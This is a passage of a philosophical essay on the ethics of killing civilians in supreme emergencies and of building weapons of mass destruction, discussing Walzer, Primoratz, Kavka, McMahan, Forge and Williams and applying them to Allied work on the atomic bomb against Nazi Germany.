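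This does remove the paradox, because Orend never says that the act is right. Primoratz objects that Orend's account misdescribes how governments decide to bomb cities. A terrified soldier in battle may lose the power to think, but political leaders and generals discuss such plans in committees, usually with time to compare the alternatives. If one of them panicked, the others would send him out. Churchill left a large record of his reasoning, which gives no sign that he acted on instinct.

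Orend could defend the excuse without appealing to instinct. A bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint may be thinking clearly, and we excuse her because we can't reasonably expect anyone to do otherwise. But the leader kills thousands of people, and many of us would expect even a frightened person not to do that. The clerk may also be justified rather than merely excused, since handing over money to save a life is usually right.

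Excuses are also personal, and bombing a city requires the work of thousands of people. A prime minister's fear can't excuse a scientist who calmly recommended working-class housing as a target, or an ally whose own country was safe. If the raid is wrong, as Orend says, such people ought to refuse to help. On Walzer's view, they could take part in a justified act and share whatever guilt came with it.

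Orend's approach resembles Bernard Williams's suggestion that some situations are so horrible that they are beyond morality, and people in them simply act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an unhappy view of reason, because on this view reason fails just when people most need it. A minister who asks whether to order the raid can still deliberate, and hearing that others may forgive him afterwards doesn't help him decide.

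### Primoratz's "moral disaster"

Primoratz keeps Walzer's idea that an extreme danger can make killing civilians right, but drops the language of dirty hands, a right to do wrong, and a duty to violate duty. He thinks it is enough to say that very weighty consequences sometimes override a very weighty prohibition.

Primoratz mainly changes the threshold. Because only the extermination or expulsion of a people meets it, he calls deliberate attacks on civilians "almost absolutely wrong". This partly answers Alexander, since a line between losing a war and losing a people is easier to defend than one between 900 lives and 1,000. Primoratz still has to decide when a massacre becomes an extermination, and how many innocent people a small nation may kill to survive.

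Primoratz judges Britain's bombing of German cities more strictly than Orend, who would excuse it, or Walzer, who would justify its first stage. He calls the campaign "an utterly indefensible and unmitigated atrocity" that compromised the Allies' just cause. In the invented example above, he would first ask whether the bombing was a way of preventing the destruction of a people. If it was not, he would judge it wrong at any value of *r*.

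Primoratz says less about guilt. If preventing a moral disaster fully justifies the killing, a leader might conclude that he has nothing to answer for. Primoratz could avoid this, without calling the leader a criminal, by saying that the victims keep their claims even when the decision was right. This is also the most defensible part of Walzer's view.

### Before the order and after it

On Walzer's account, a government that has found no other way to survive should admit to itself that it is about to kill innocent people, and should stop killing them when the emergency ends. Afterwards the country should find some way to acknowledge the wrong. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer observes that Britain did not honour Arthur Harris, who led the bombing of German cities, as it honoured other commanders. He sees moral value in the country's attempt to dissociate itself from the bombing in this way.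 But Harris took more than his share of the disgrace, since Churchill had approved the policy and kept his reputation.

Primoratz would have the government first ask a more definite question, whether the enemy is about to exterminate or expel a people. To answer it, the government would need evidence of the enemy's intentions as well as its military strength. It could then plan openly for the killing as a last resort, because on his account the killing could be right. After the war, an inquiry could check what the government had known and whether the bombing had any real prospect of preventing the disaster. If the danger was only defeat, even a sincere fear of losing would not justify the bombing.

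On Orend's account, a government cannot be given permission in advance to attack civilians. Its lawyers and officers should treat the ban on such attacks as absolute, and anyone calm enough to refuse an order to break it ought to refuse. Afterwards a court or the public would have to judge how much pressure each person had been under, and Orend says the excuse depends on the exact circumstances. It could hardly cover people who had planned the attacks long in advance. The RAF had spent twenty years preparing to bomb an enemy's cities, which is too long for its planners to have been acting out of mortal terror.

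## Whether making a weapon is as wrong as using it

Unlike the RAF's planners, who knew they were preparing to bomb cities, a weapons designer may not know how his work will be used. He may think his government will use the weapon only against warships, or that its existence will deter an enemy from attacking anyone. Even an absolute ban on killing civilians, such as Anscombe's, doesn't by itself forbid his work, because the finished weapon hasn't yet killed anyone.

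Anyone who wants to apply the ban on using a weapon of mass killing to its maker as well needs a further principle, which might concern what the maker intends, what he helps others to do, or what he can know about the future. The maker may reply that someone worse will make the weapon if he refuses.

### Intending to use the weapon

Philosophers worked out the argument from intention most fully in the debate over nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, calls it the Deontologist's Argument. It has three steps:

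1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a deterrent policy has to threaten.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
3. Any credible policy of nuclear deterrence rests on a conditional intention to use the weapons.

If all three are true, deterrence is wrong even when it succeeds and nobody ever fires a missile. Building the weapons to deter then seems wrong too. McMahan opposes nuclear deterrence but thinks this is a bad argument against it.

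He accepts that a strike on a remote military base might spare civilians and be proportionate, but he thinks threats of such strikes deter mainly because the fighting might escalate. The final threat behind the policy is the destruction of cities.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, calls the second step the Wrongful Intentions Principle and explains why it seems obvious. If a man sets out to commit murder but his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think he is as bad as a murderer. Making the intention conditional doesn't seem to excuse it. Someone who has resolved to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly innocent just because the neighbour never insults him again.

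McMahan considers two other reasons for accepting the principle. One is that intending a wrong makes a person more likely to do it. But a deterrent intention may make nuclear war less likely, so this reason makes the argument a calculation of consequences. The other is that such intentions corrupt the people who have them. McMahan finds this bizarre as an objection to deterrence, because it implies that the policy's victims are Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher rather than the people their missiles might kill. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the intention is wrong in itself.

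Defenders of deterrence often attack the third step by arguing that the leaders may be bluffing, or may not have decided what they would do. McMahan answers that their officers must still be ready to fire on command, and that in a democracy no politician could run for office on a promise to bluff.

The theologian Paul Ramsey thought that possessing the weapons might be enough to deter an enemy, who could never be sure what their owner would do in the fury of war. *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* draws a similar contrast between deterrence as a deliberate threat and deterrence as a situation of chance that exists whatever policy countries choose. Walzer rejected Ramsey's suggestion because a soldier can own a rifle without any thought of shooting civilians, whereas the bomb deters only because it can kill whole populations. In his view, people are responsible for "the threats they live by", spoken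 or not. This seems right about governments, but a government can be responsible for an unspoken threat without intending to carry it out.

### Kavka's paradox

Kavka accepts that deterrence may require a real intention to retaliate, but denies that forming it must be wrong. He describes a "Special Deterrent Situation", in which a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't safely bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose the bluff. If it sincerely intends to retaliate, its rival will very likely not attack. But if the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, and the nation knows it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concludes that the nation would be right to form the intention, even though acting on it would be wrong.

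People usually intend to do something because they want to do it or want its results. A nation that intends to retaliate may want only to deter its enemy, and if the intention succeeds in doing so, the nation never acts on it. Kavka argues that we must consider this deterrent effect as well as the intended act when we judge the intention morally.

His argument needs one moral assumption, which is that a person should do what has the best expected results when an enormous harm is at stake, people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, and there is at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He adds the last condition so that absolutists can accept the assumption, since a ban on killing the innocent doesn't automatically forbid running a small risk of killing them later. Absolutists can escape the paradox by also forbidding wrongful intentions, such risks, or deliberately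 making oneself less virtuous, but they would have to defend each extra ban separately.

The intention is also hard to form, because a good and rational person who knows that retaliation would be wrong can't simply decide to intend it. He would first have to make himself worse, perhaps through re-education that left him vengeful, and Kavka thinks this might be right. Nagel called a justified sacrifice of integrity incoherent, but Kavka answers that a person can rightly start a process that later corrupts him. The philosopher David Gauthier thought that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. David Lewis sides with Kavka in *Devil's Bargains*, but warns that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical.

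A defender who can't form the intention to retaliate might leave retaliation to someone or something else. Kavka mentions people known to be eager for revenge and machines programmed to retaliate automatically. Walzer denies that such a machine would solve the moral problem. No official would have to decide anything between the enemy's attack and the reply, but the people who designed the program, or the leaders who ordered it, would be responsible for the reply because they had planned it and intended it to happen if the enemy attacked.

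Making a weapon comes closest to using it when the weapon is an automatic system, because its designer has removed the chance that someone will refuse to use it. The designer of an ordinary bomb can still say that other people will have to decide whether to drop it.

### McMahan's objections

McMahan asks supporters of the Deontologist's Argument how strict the ban on intentions is. If the ban on using the weapons is absolute but the ban on intending to use them isn't, a defender of deterrence can admit that the intention is an evil but call it small compared with a nuclear attack. Whether deterrence is justified then depends on its consequences. If both bans are absolute, McMahan thinks that running a deterrent nobody ever fires would be as wrong as destroying cities, which he finds absurd.

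He doubts that supporters of the argument believe this themselves. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops wrote that it was unacceptable to intend to kill the innocent as part of a strategy of deterrence. Yet they also gave deterrence "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance", which they would never have given to burning cities.

Absolutists can reply that two forbidden acts need not be equally bad, since killing a hundred people is worse than killing one. McMahan agrees but says the difference lies in the results and the killer's character, and that the acts are still equally wrong. If "equally wrong" means only that both acts are forbidden, an absolutist such as Anscombe could accept it. But she would then have to demand that governments give up the deterrent at once, a demand the bishops did not make.

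McMahan also describes two small countries, each facing a hostile nuclear power. Sinceria's leaders have decided to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have heard the Deontologist's Argument and deliberately leave the question open, though they might well fire if attacked. Their enemies sense the hesitation, so Incertia is more likely to be attacked.

Suppose Sinceria has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and a 90 per cent chance of retaliating if it is. The chance that it will use its weapons is then 0.9 per cent. If Incertia's figures are 5 per cent and 40 per cent, its chance is 2 per cent. Incertia is more than twice as likely to destroy cities, but according to the Deontologist's Argument only Sinceria's leaders do wrong.

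In another of McMahan's cases, a head of state has sole control over her country's nuclear weapons and is certain that she would never use them. Her bluff would almost certainly prevent an attack that would kill millions. But her officers believe the threat and are ready to obey, so they have the forbidden intention. He thinks it would be absurd to tell her to give up the deterrent, since there is no chance anyone will fire the weapons.

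These cases suggest that the risk of someone using the weapons is what matters, and that intentions matter largely because they usually affect that risk. McMahan therefore argues instead that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing something wrong, or to support a policy that makes it possible for others to do it with one's authorisation. He thinks this gives citizens of a democracy a strong reason to oppose nuclear deterrence, because they would be risking the murder of millions in their name.

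### The builder who means only to deter

Suppose a physicist builds a bomb, as some who feared Hitler did, so that his government can deter an enemy who may be building one too. He has no power to drop it and hopes that nobody will. The second step of the Deontologist's Argument doesn't clearly apply to him, because he doesn't intend, even conditionally, to destroy a city.

If the threat has to be sincere, he does intend that ministers and bomber crews be ready to destroy cities. But as Kavka showed, wanting them to have that intention is different from wanting them to act on it. McMahan notices a similar gap in the case of the bluffing leader, whose officers have the intention she lacks. He says a further principle may be needed, against causing other people to do or intend wrong.

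McMahan's own argument about risk applies more easily to the builder. Nobody can drop a bomb that doesn't exist, so a physicist who helps build the first one helps create the whole risk of its use, however peaceful his hopes. But McMahan accepts that much worse consequences of the alternative could override this principle, so a builder who thought the danger great enough could agree with him and keep working on the bomb.

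### Helping other people to do wrong

Catholic moral theology has long distinguished between formal and material cooperation in someone else's wrongdoing. Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012) provisionally defines a person's cooperation with someone else's aim as formal if he shares that person's intention, and material if the aim lies outside his own intention.

A man who drives robbers to a bank so that they can rob it cooperates formally, while a bus driver who foresees that some of his passengers will do wrong cooperates only materially. The bus driver example comes from Bioethics in Brief's *Cooperation with Evil*, which also mentions taxpayers whose money may fund weapons of mass destruction. Some Catholic writers think people ought to pay those taxes anyway.

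On this view, formal cooperation in wrongdoing is always wrong, even when the motive is good. *Cooperation in evil or complicity in evil?* gives the example of someone who advises a criminal to shoot only at his victim's legs, or to pick a victim who isn't a child. The adviser wants to reduce the harm, but he still recommends a wrongful act. He could have told the criminal not to shoot children without recommending that he shoot anyone. A scientist who urges his government to drop its bomb on a smaller city is in much the same position, which he could avoid by urging it not to bomb cities.

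A physicist who helps build a weapon can hate the idea of destroying a city and still share the intention to do it. Thomistica points out that intending something isn't the same as wanting it, since otherwise nobody could be coerced into formal cooperation.

Catholic moralists usually allow material cooperation if there is a serious enough reason for it. They consider how grave the wrong is, how close the contribution is to it, and how much the wrongdoer depends on the help. A taxpayer's contribution to the bomb is remote, while a physicist who designs it is much closer and may be impossible for his government to replace. If his task is to calculate the height at which an explosion will flatten the most houses, he will also find it hard to say that he does not intend the destruction of cities.

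The doctrine therefore condemns a builder who means his government to destroy cities, but it doesn't clearly forbid building a bomb for deterrence. If the builder shares his government's intention to retaliate against cities, whether his cooperation is wrong depends on whether a conditional intention to do wrong is itself wrong, a point Kavka and McMahan dispute. If the government hasn't decided how to use the bomb, there may be no wrongful intention for him to share. Frisch and Peierls recommended starting work even though they doubted that Britain could ever properly use the bomb. If his cooperation is only material, a grave enough danger might justify it.

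### What the Church has said about possession

If possessing nuclear weapons is wrong in itself, a designer who builds one so that his government can possess it cooperates formally in that wrong, however the government plans to use it. Over the past four decades, the Catholic Church has moved towards the view that possession is wrong in itself, though not all its statements make the same claim.

Sagan recounts in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* that the American bishops accepted deterrence in 1983 only as a "transitional strategy" and tied their acceptance to progress towards disarmament. The Holy See's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* warns that modern war gives those who possess atomic, biological or chemical weapons the opportunity to commit crimes such as the destruction of whole cities. It also objects that spending on ever new types of weapons takes help away from the poor. Both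 are serious complaints about having the weapons, but neither shows that possession is as wrong as use.

Pope Francis went further and condemned possession as well as use, but he may not have thought possession intrinsically evil, or as bad as use. A Catholic could agree with him that possession is wrong and still think a government should disarm in stages if disarming at once would be dangerous.

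His successor, Leo XIV, has attacked the claim that the weapons bring peace. In July 2026 The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV urges nuclear disarmament in new book* reported on his foreword to a collection of his own addresses. Hoffman (2026), in *Pope Leo, His Church Splintered by Schism, Doubles Down on Anti-War Crusade*, quotes him as writing that "it is not atomic weapons that generate peace, but disarmament". ICN's *Pope appeals for an end to wars and the arms race* reports that he called for an end to the arms race at his weekly audience on 25 November.

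Leo's remark is about what produces peace, so someone could agree with it and still ask whether a country may keep its existing bombs while it negotiates. Building a new bomb is harder to reconcile with his remark or with the bishops' earlier position. A government that already has a deterrent can at least claim to be keeping it while it works toward disarmament, but a country that builds its first bomb is moving away from disarmament.

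### What designers cannot know

The philosopher John Forge bases his case against weapons research mainly on what designers can't know. His view became stricter over time. In *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge (2004) argued that engineers are responsible for the ways their tools can be used and have a duty not to provide the means to harm. He denied that any weapon is inherently defensive. A missile shield, for example, protects a city but also makes it safer for the city's government to attack first.

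In that paper Forge said explicitly that his account was not absolutist. He allowed weapons research if there was a strong assurance that the results would "only be used as a just means in a just cause". An engineer could meet that condition in principle, but he would need remarkable confidence in his government and its successors.

Forge later concluded that no weapons research is ever permissible. He defines weapons research as work that aims to design a new or improved weapon, or something needed to use one. He thinks such work needs a justification because it provides the means to harm, and that the only possible justification is that the weapon will prevent harm without causing too much. Whether it will depends on who uses it, against whom and when. But a design can outlast the war that prompted it, and other people can copy or improve it. Forge notes that rockets used in warfare in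 India inspired William Congreve to design a British rocket.

Forge concludes that a weapons designer can never justify his work, because he would have to know how people will use his weapon in circumstances he can't foresee. The atomic bomb fits the argument well, because the Americans used it against Japan and not against the country its early advocates had feared.

Forge doesn't accept deterrence as a justification for making weapons. A weapon deters because it can do harm, so a designer can't produce something that only deters. A bomb that prevents one attack might also make another possible, or pass to a government with different aims.

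Forge bases his "never" on this uncertainty and on the duty not to provide the means to harm, not on pacifism. He accepts that defence can justify some wars. He also finds that pacifism doesn't strictly rule out weapons research. A pacifist who would never fight could still want weapons to deter others from starting a war, because an empty threat may work if the enemy believes it. Many pacifists would object to making the threat, but that objection is a further belief, beyond the refusal to fight. Forge is closest to the contingent pacifists, since he agrees with them that nobody can fully calculate whether a war will do more good than harm.

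Critics can reply that a person who refuses to design a weapon doesn't know the future either. An engineer who declined to work on British fighter aircraft in the 1930s couldn't have known how many people might die because he refused. If ignorance of distant effects makes designing the aircraft impossible to justify, it might seem to make refusing impossible to justify too. Forge's best answer is that people need a justification for providing the means to harm but not for declining to provide them. That view is reasonable, but it means that much of his argument rests on this duty, since uncertainty alone wouldn't favour refusal.

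Another reply is that Forge asks for too much knowledge. Commanders have to act on estimates, and so do governments deciding whether to resist an invasion. If some defensive wars are just, it is odd that nobody could ever have been justified in designing the defenders' weapons. Forge might say the defenders should fight with existing weapons, but an aggressor who keeps improving his weapons would soon defeat a country that had stopped. A worldwide end to weapons research would avoid this problem and is therefore a good aim, but it doesn't settle what an engineer should do while other countries continue.

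The long life of a design counts against its designer only if other people wouldn't have produced it soon anyway. If they would have had it three years later, he is responsible for bringing it forward by three years, which can matter a great deal in a war, but not for everything anyone does with it afterwards.

These replies seem strong enough to defeat the claim that making weapons is never justified, but they leave Forge's earlier position mostly intact. They are also weaker for the atomic bomb than for a fighter aircraft. A physicist in 1940 could see that the knowledge of how to build the bomb would outlast Hitler and that even one misuse might destroy a city. He had much less reason to think that anyone could guarantee a just use, as Forge's earlier paper required.

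### George the chemist

An engineer who accepts all this may still think that his refusal would achieve nothing. Bernard Williams invented a case to test that thought. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his argument, George has just earned his doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to go out to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical warfare.

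George opposes chemical warfare and says he can't accept the job. The older man isn't keen on such weapons either, but he tells George that refusing won't close the laboratory, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with greater zeal. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

A utilitarian can easily conclude that George should take the job, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart, Williams considers whether less obvious effects could change this answer. George might feel guilty, but a consistent utilitarian would have to call that guilt irrational if taking the job was right. George's example might mislead others, but he is too little known for many people to follow it.

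Williams objects to the idea behind the calculation, that a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent others from doing as for what he does himself. George may have built part of his life around his opposition to chemical warfare. A utilitarian would tell him to set that opposition aside because another chemist's zeal has changed which choice would have the best consequences. Williams calls this demand "an attack on his integrity" because it treats George as a channel through which everyone's aims produce the best result, when his actions should come from his own convictions.

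Williams allows that a person may sometimes be right to do something terrible to stop others from doing worse. In his companion case, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim will shoot one, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams doesn't find the answer obvious, but he supposes that utilitarians are probably right that Jim should shoot, even though he thinks they are wrong about George.

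He doesn't fully explain the difference, but he suggests it may matter that the people in danger are standing in front of Jim, while George's possible victims are unknown people who may die in some future war. It isn't clear that this should count for much, since people gassed in ten years' time will be as real as the villagers. A better explanation may be that Jim knows what his act will achieve, while George can only guess how much he would slow the research, and the laboratory may dismiss him if he works too slowly.

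The appeal to integrity gives George a good reason to refuse, but it doesn't show that nobody may make chemical weapons. A chemist without George's convictions would have no such commitment to betray. One who had devoted his life to defeating Nazism might even feel that integrity required him to build the most powerful weapon he could. Showing that he was wrong would require an argument about the people the weapon might kill, and Williams's case isn't meant to provide one.

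The utilitarian's reasoning about George does not apply to every case in which someone says "someone worse will do it." George keeps a more zealous man out of the job by taking it, but a country that races to build a weapon before its enemy does not stop the enemy's scientists from working. If both countries succeed, there are two weapons where there might have been one, and the first country's work may have encouraged the second's. The race argument, that one must build a dangerous technology because a worse actor will otherwise build it first, therefore needs a further reason. The first country might be able to deter or defeat the enemy with its weapon, but either plan raises the earlier questions about intention and risk again.

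### A permanent emergency

Walzer writes that, with nuclear weapons, "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition." A country that follows the rules of war against an ordinary enemy accepts a disadvantage, but it can usually compensate in other ways. He argues that a country cannot defend itself against an enemy willing to use nuclear weapons, and can compensate only by threatening to reply in kind. He therefore expects any state that faces a nuclear adversary to build a bomb if it can.

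Walzer admits that threatening nuclear retaliation is wrong. He compares it to a police force deterring murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends, which would be immoral even if the police never had to kill anyone. He still accepts nuclear deterrence because he sees no other practical policy in a world of suspicious sovereign states. Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* describes this as reluctant approval.

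Walzer defends the threat by saying that "we threaten evil in order not to do it". McMahan finds this plainly absurd if it means that deterrence stops us from using the weapons, since we couldn't use them if we gave them up. It makes more sense as a claim about preventing anyone from waging nuclear war. But then a government is threatening murder to stop others from committing it, which an absolutist will reject for the same reason as before.

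An emergency that never ends is also hard to recognise as an exception. Walzer's requirement of imminence was meant to make leaders wait until the last minute, but when the danger is permanent, there is no such moment to wait for. Governments can build the weapons in peacetime, train generations of crews to use them and replace them as they wear out. By then the supposed exception has become the rule, and noncombatant immunity no longer limits what a government may threaten.

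He also seems to relax the test of how terrible the danger must be. His defence of the early raids on Germany depended on the special evil of Nazism. He says that defending deterrence requires no similar judgement about Stalinism, and that it is enough if a country would lose values central to its existence as an independent state by surrendering. Many countries could say the same of an ordinary defeat, and he had treated losing independence as a lesser evil than massacre. He could answer that nuclear war threatens to destroy both sides totally, and perhaps everyone else, which is certainly a grave enough danger, but the weapons themselves create much of it.

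Each side can therefore justify its bomb by pointing to the other's. Walzer sees that this reasoning will spread the weapons, and says that each new balance of terror is justified, or not, in the same way as the first. Bass is less accommodating in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, which examines supreme emergency alongside other arguments for acquiring nuclear weapons, such as self-defence and national pride, and finds most of them badly flawed. He proposes a stringent standard, drawn from both halves of just war theory, under which a country could not justify its bomb simply by pointing to someone else's.

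Walzer has two replies to the charge that his exception leaves nothing of the rule. The first is that he permits much less in the nuclear case than in the case of Britain in 1940. He would have allowed Britain to kill civilians, but he allows a nuclear-armed government only to threaten them. He calls nuclear war morally unacceptable and says that carrying out massive retaliation would be pure destructiveness. This limit is important, but the threat depends on thousands of people whom the armed forces have trained to obey at once if the order comes.

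Walzer's other reply is that a supreme emergency is "never a stable position". Governments must look for ways out, even at some risk, and may keep the threat only until another path to peace is available. A country that made no effort to escape would lose its excuse, even if its enemy remained just as dangerous. But Walzer says it isn't his purpose to suggest what the alternatives might look like, and he doesn't say how much risk a government must accept in looking for one.

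## Whether the Nazi threat justified work on the atomic bomb

Walzer's permanent emergency exists because several countries already have nuclear weapons. In 1939 no country had any, and the physicists who wanted to build the first one feared a single enemy, Nazi Germany, which Walzer uses as his standard for the worst threats. If fear of an enemy can ever justify making a weapon of mass killing, it should do so in this case.

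Walzer wrote his tests for leaders who are about to kill civilians, but a physicist who says that Hitler left him no choice is also pleading necessity. He too has to show that the danger was terrible and imminent, that nothing else would have averted it, and that he stopped working on the bomb once the danger had passed.

### What a Nazi victory would have meant

A Nazi victory would have met even Primoratz's strict standard, the extermination of a people or its expulsion from its homeland. In 1941 German planners expected tens of millions of people in the occupied Soviet Union to starve so that Germany could take their food. A plan to settle Germans in eastern Europe called for removing about 31 million of the people living there. By August 1941 the regime had gassed some 70,000 disabled people. By the end of that year its forces had murdered at least half a million Jews in the Soviet Union,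 and by February 1942 about two million Soviet prisoners of war had died in German captivity. In all, the Nazis and their collaborators murdered some six million Jews. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that about 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers worked on the V-2 rocket, and that a third of them died.

The physicists who began work in 1939 and 1940 could not have known most of this, because it had not yet happened. But many of them knew the regime at first hand. In *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, Wellerstein (2015) points out that Einstein, Frisch, Peierls and Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who worked with Einstein on the letter to Roosevelt, were all émigrés of Jewish descent. They rightly expected the worst of Hitler.

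### Defeat in the field and a German bomb

In the National Security Archive interview, Rotblat recalled thinking in 1939 that Hitler could win the war if he had the bomb. That thought combines two dangers that need to be considered separately: Germany might defeat its enemies with the forces it already had, or it might build an atomic bomb.

Walzer judged that defeat by ordinary means was close from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. Frisch and Peierls wrote just before that period, and they thought a bomb might come quickly. They put the critical size, the smallest amount of the rare isotope uranium-235 that will explode, at about a pound, and wrote that separating enough of it would take several months in the most favourable circumstances. They were much too optimistic. The Americans eventually needed roughly 70 kilograms of enriched uranium for a single bomb.

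A committee of British scientists, the MAUD Committee (1941), then examined the idea in detail. It reported in July 1941 that a bomb with 25 pounds of active material would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. The Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942. Work began on its electromagnetic uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in February 1943, the month the Germans surrendered at Stalingrad. So the bomb could not have saved Britain from the danger of 1940 to 1942, and large-scale production began only as that danger was passing.

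A member of the committee could have replied that he did not know the emergency would pass. Germany had just invaded the Soviet Union, the United States was not yet in the war, and a bomb in 1943 might have rescued a Britain that was still losing. This was a sensible reason for a government to take the project seriously, but a defeat that might threaten in two or three years is not imminent in Walzer's sense.

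No one knew when Germany might have an atomic bomb. Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had no information that anyone else had thought of the idea, and said it was quite possible that nobody in Germany had. To find out, they suggested that the government look for unusual German purchases of uranium, or trace the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented what they considered the best method of separating isotopes. But they warned that a separation plant might be too small to attract attention. The American plants turned out to be among the largest industrial works in the world. By underestimating the task, Frisch and Peierls made a German bomb seem closer and easier to hide than it was.

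The best argument for starting work on the bomb was about lead time. To have a counter-threat ready when the enemy gets a bomb, a country has to start work at least as far ahead as a bomb takes to build. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal start, so a reply to a German bomb in mid-1944 had to begin by mid-1941. Nobody in Britain knew when Germany would have a bomb, and a cautious planner would use the earliest date he found plausible. Walzer wants leaders to wait until the last minute, which for starting work on a bomb may come years before the danger itself.

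This is a much looser idea of imminence than Walzer's. It would be outrageous as a justification for bombing cities, because it would let a government kill people over something an enemy might do years later. It is easier to accept as a reason for starting research, since a government can cancel a project if the danger turns out to be imaginary. But the argument then holds only if the government is willing to cancel the project.

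Fear of a German bomb could also make guesses sound like intelligence. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones. Walzer says that a leader's sense of danger must not be hysterical or self-serving. Compton was probably sincere, but the fear also served his interests, because he wanted more support for his own work. Still, Wellerstein thinks such fears were arguably reasonable until 1942. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany had some of the best physicists in the world.

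The bomb's builders could therefore defend their work by citing the danger of a German bomb, but not the danger of defeat on which Walzer based his defense of the early raids on German cities.

### How far the German project got

The German project never came close to building a bomb. The historian Mark Walker describes a few dozen scientists experimenting with model reactors and isotope separation while Germany seemed to be winning without new weapons. He writes that around the end of 1941 the army decided the research could not influence the outcome of the war and passed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, expressed doubts about a bomb at a meeting with Albert Speer, the armaments minister. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* treats this meeting as the end of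 the idea of a German bomb. The research continued with Speer's support, but the Germans never got a reactor to run.

The American bomb effort was far larger than the German one. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole German effort, compared with about 2 billion dollars for the American one. Heisenberg's last reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, used about 1,400 kilograms of heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. An American reactor that started up in May 1944 used about 6,300 kilograms, and even that reactor was too weak to make plutonium efficiently.

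Historians disagree about how close the early race for the bomb was. Walker considers the German and Allied projects comparable until the summer of 1942. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, replies that the British and Americans already understood far more about how a bomb would work. Reed and his co-authors go further in their 2026 paper and argue that a German bomb programme did not fail but "was never started". They think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. A few plutonium bombs might just have been possible by 1944 if Germany had launched an all-out effort in about mid-1940, but nobody there had worked out the physics of a bomb as Frisch and Peierls had.

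The builders were wrong about the danger, but that does not settle whether they were justified. A person who shoots a man pointing a realistic toy gun at him may have acted reasonably on what he knew. The better question is what the Allies could have found out. Popp and colleagues note that some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared in German journals during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls followed this literature for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme, which he found reassuring on the whole. An intelligence officer could not have relied on the papers, since they might have been a deception, but they were still evidence, and some were available before the Americans started building their factories.

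Germany and the United States each also saw the other's suspected research as a reason to continue their own, though only the United States was building a bomb. Heisenberg told German leaders that the Americans were probably working on uranium, so Germany needed to continue its research. James Conant, an American science adviser, was hesitant about the bomb until September 1941, when he decided that if anyone was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first" (quoted in Nuclear Museum, 2014). Walker (2024) argues in the introduction to *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that without the apparent German threat there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards.

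### Other ways to stop Hitler

Even a real danger doesn't justify building such a weapon if something less terrible would deal with it. The Allies had several alternatives, though none was certain to work.

The Allies could attack the German project directly. Germany depended on heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway, which at first produced only about 10 kilograms a month. Norwegian saboteurs damaged the plant in February 1943, American bombers attacked it that November, and in early 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the plant's remaining stock. These attacks had a clear military target, and though they killed some civilians, they killed far fewer than an atomic bomb would. However, a country could make a uranium bomb without heavy water, and the MAUD Committee, which had noticed Germany's interest in heavy water, thought its uses unlikely to be of immediate value in the war. Stopping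 the supply therefore could not have reassured anyone completely.

The Allies could also bomb the factories that a German project would need. Popp and colleagues think a plant like Oak Ridge would have been very vulnerable to air raids. Frisch and Peierls had not expected such a plant to be so conspicuous, but by 1943 the Americans knew from their own construction sites how hard it would be to hide one.

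Another possibility was to win the war before Germany could finish a bomb. The American physicist I. I. Rabi turned down a senior post at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and stayed with his work on radar. He told Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, that the Allies could lose the war for lack of radar. He also disliked the idea of three centuries of physics culminating in a weapon of mass destruction. Oppenheimer replied that he thought the Nazis left them no choice but to develop it. Rabi's choice was not entirely innocent, since airborne radar helped British crews find German cities at night, and he later advised Los Alamos as a consultant. But radar helped against dangers that Britain actually faced, such as submarines and bombers, and physicists working on it could see results within months.

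None of these alternatives would have helped much if Germany had suddenly produced a bomb. Frisch and Peierls wanted a counter-threat for that case, and Rotblat accepted their reasoning but later thought it was mistaken. In a 1985 essay quoted in Miller's *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), he wrote that deterrence "would not have worked with a psychopath like Hitler". He thought that Hitler's last order from the Berlin bunker would very likely have been to destroy London, whatever the consequences for Germany.

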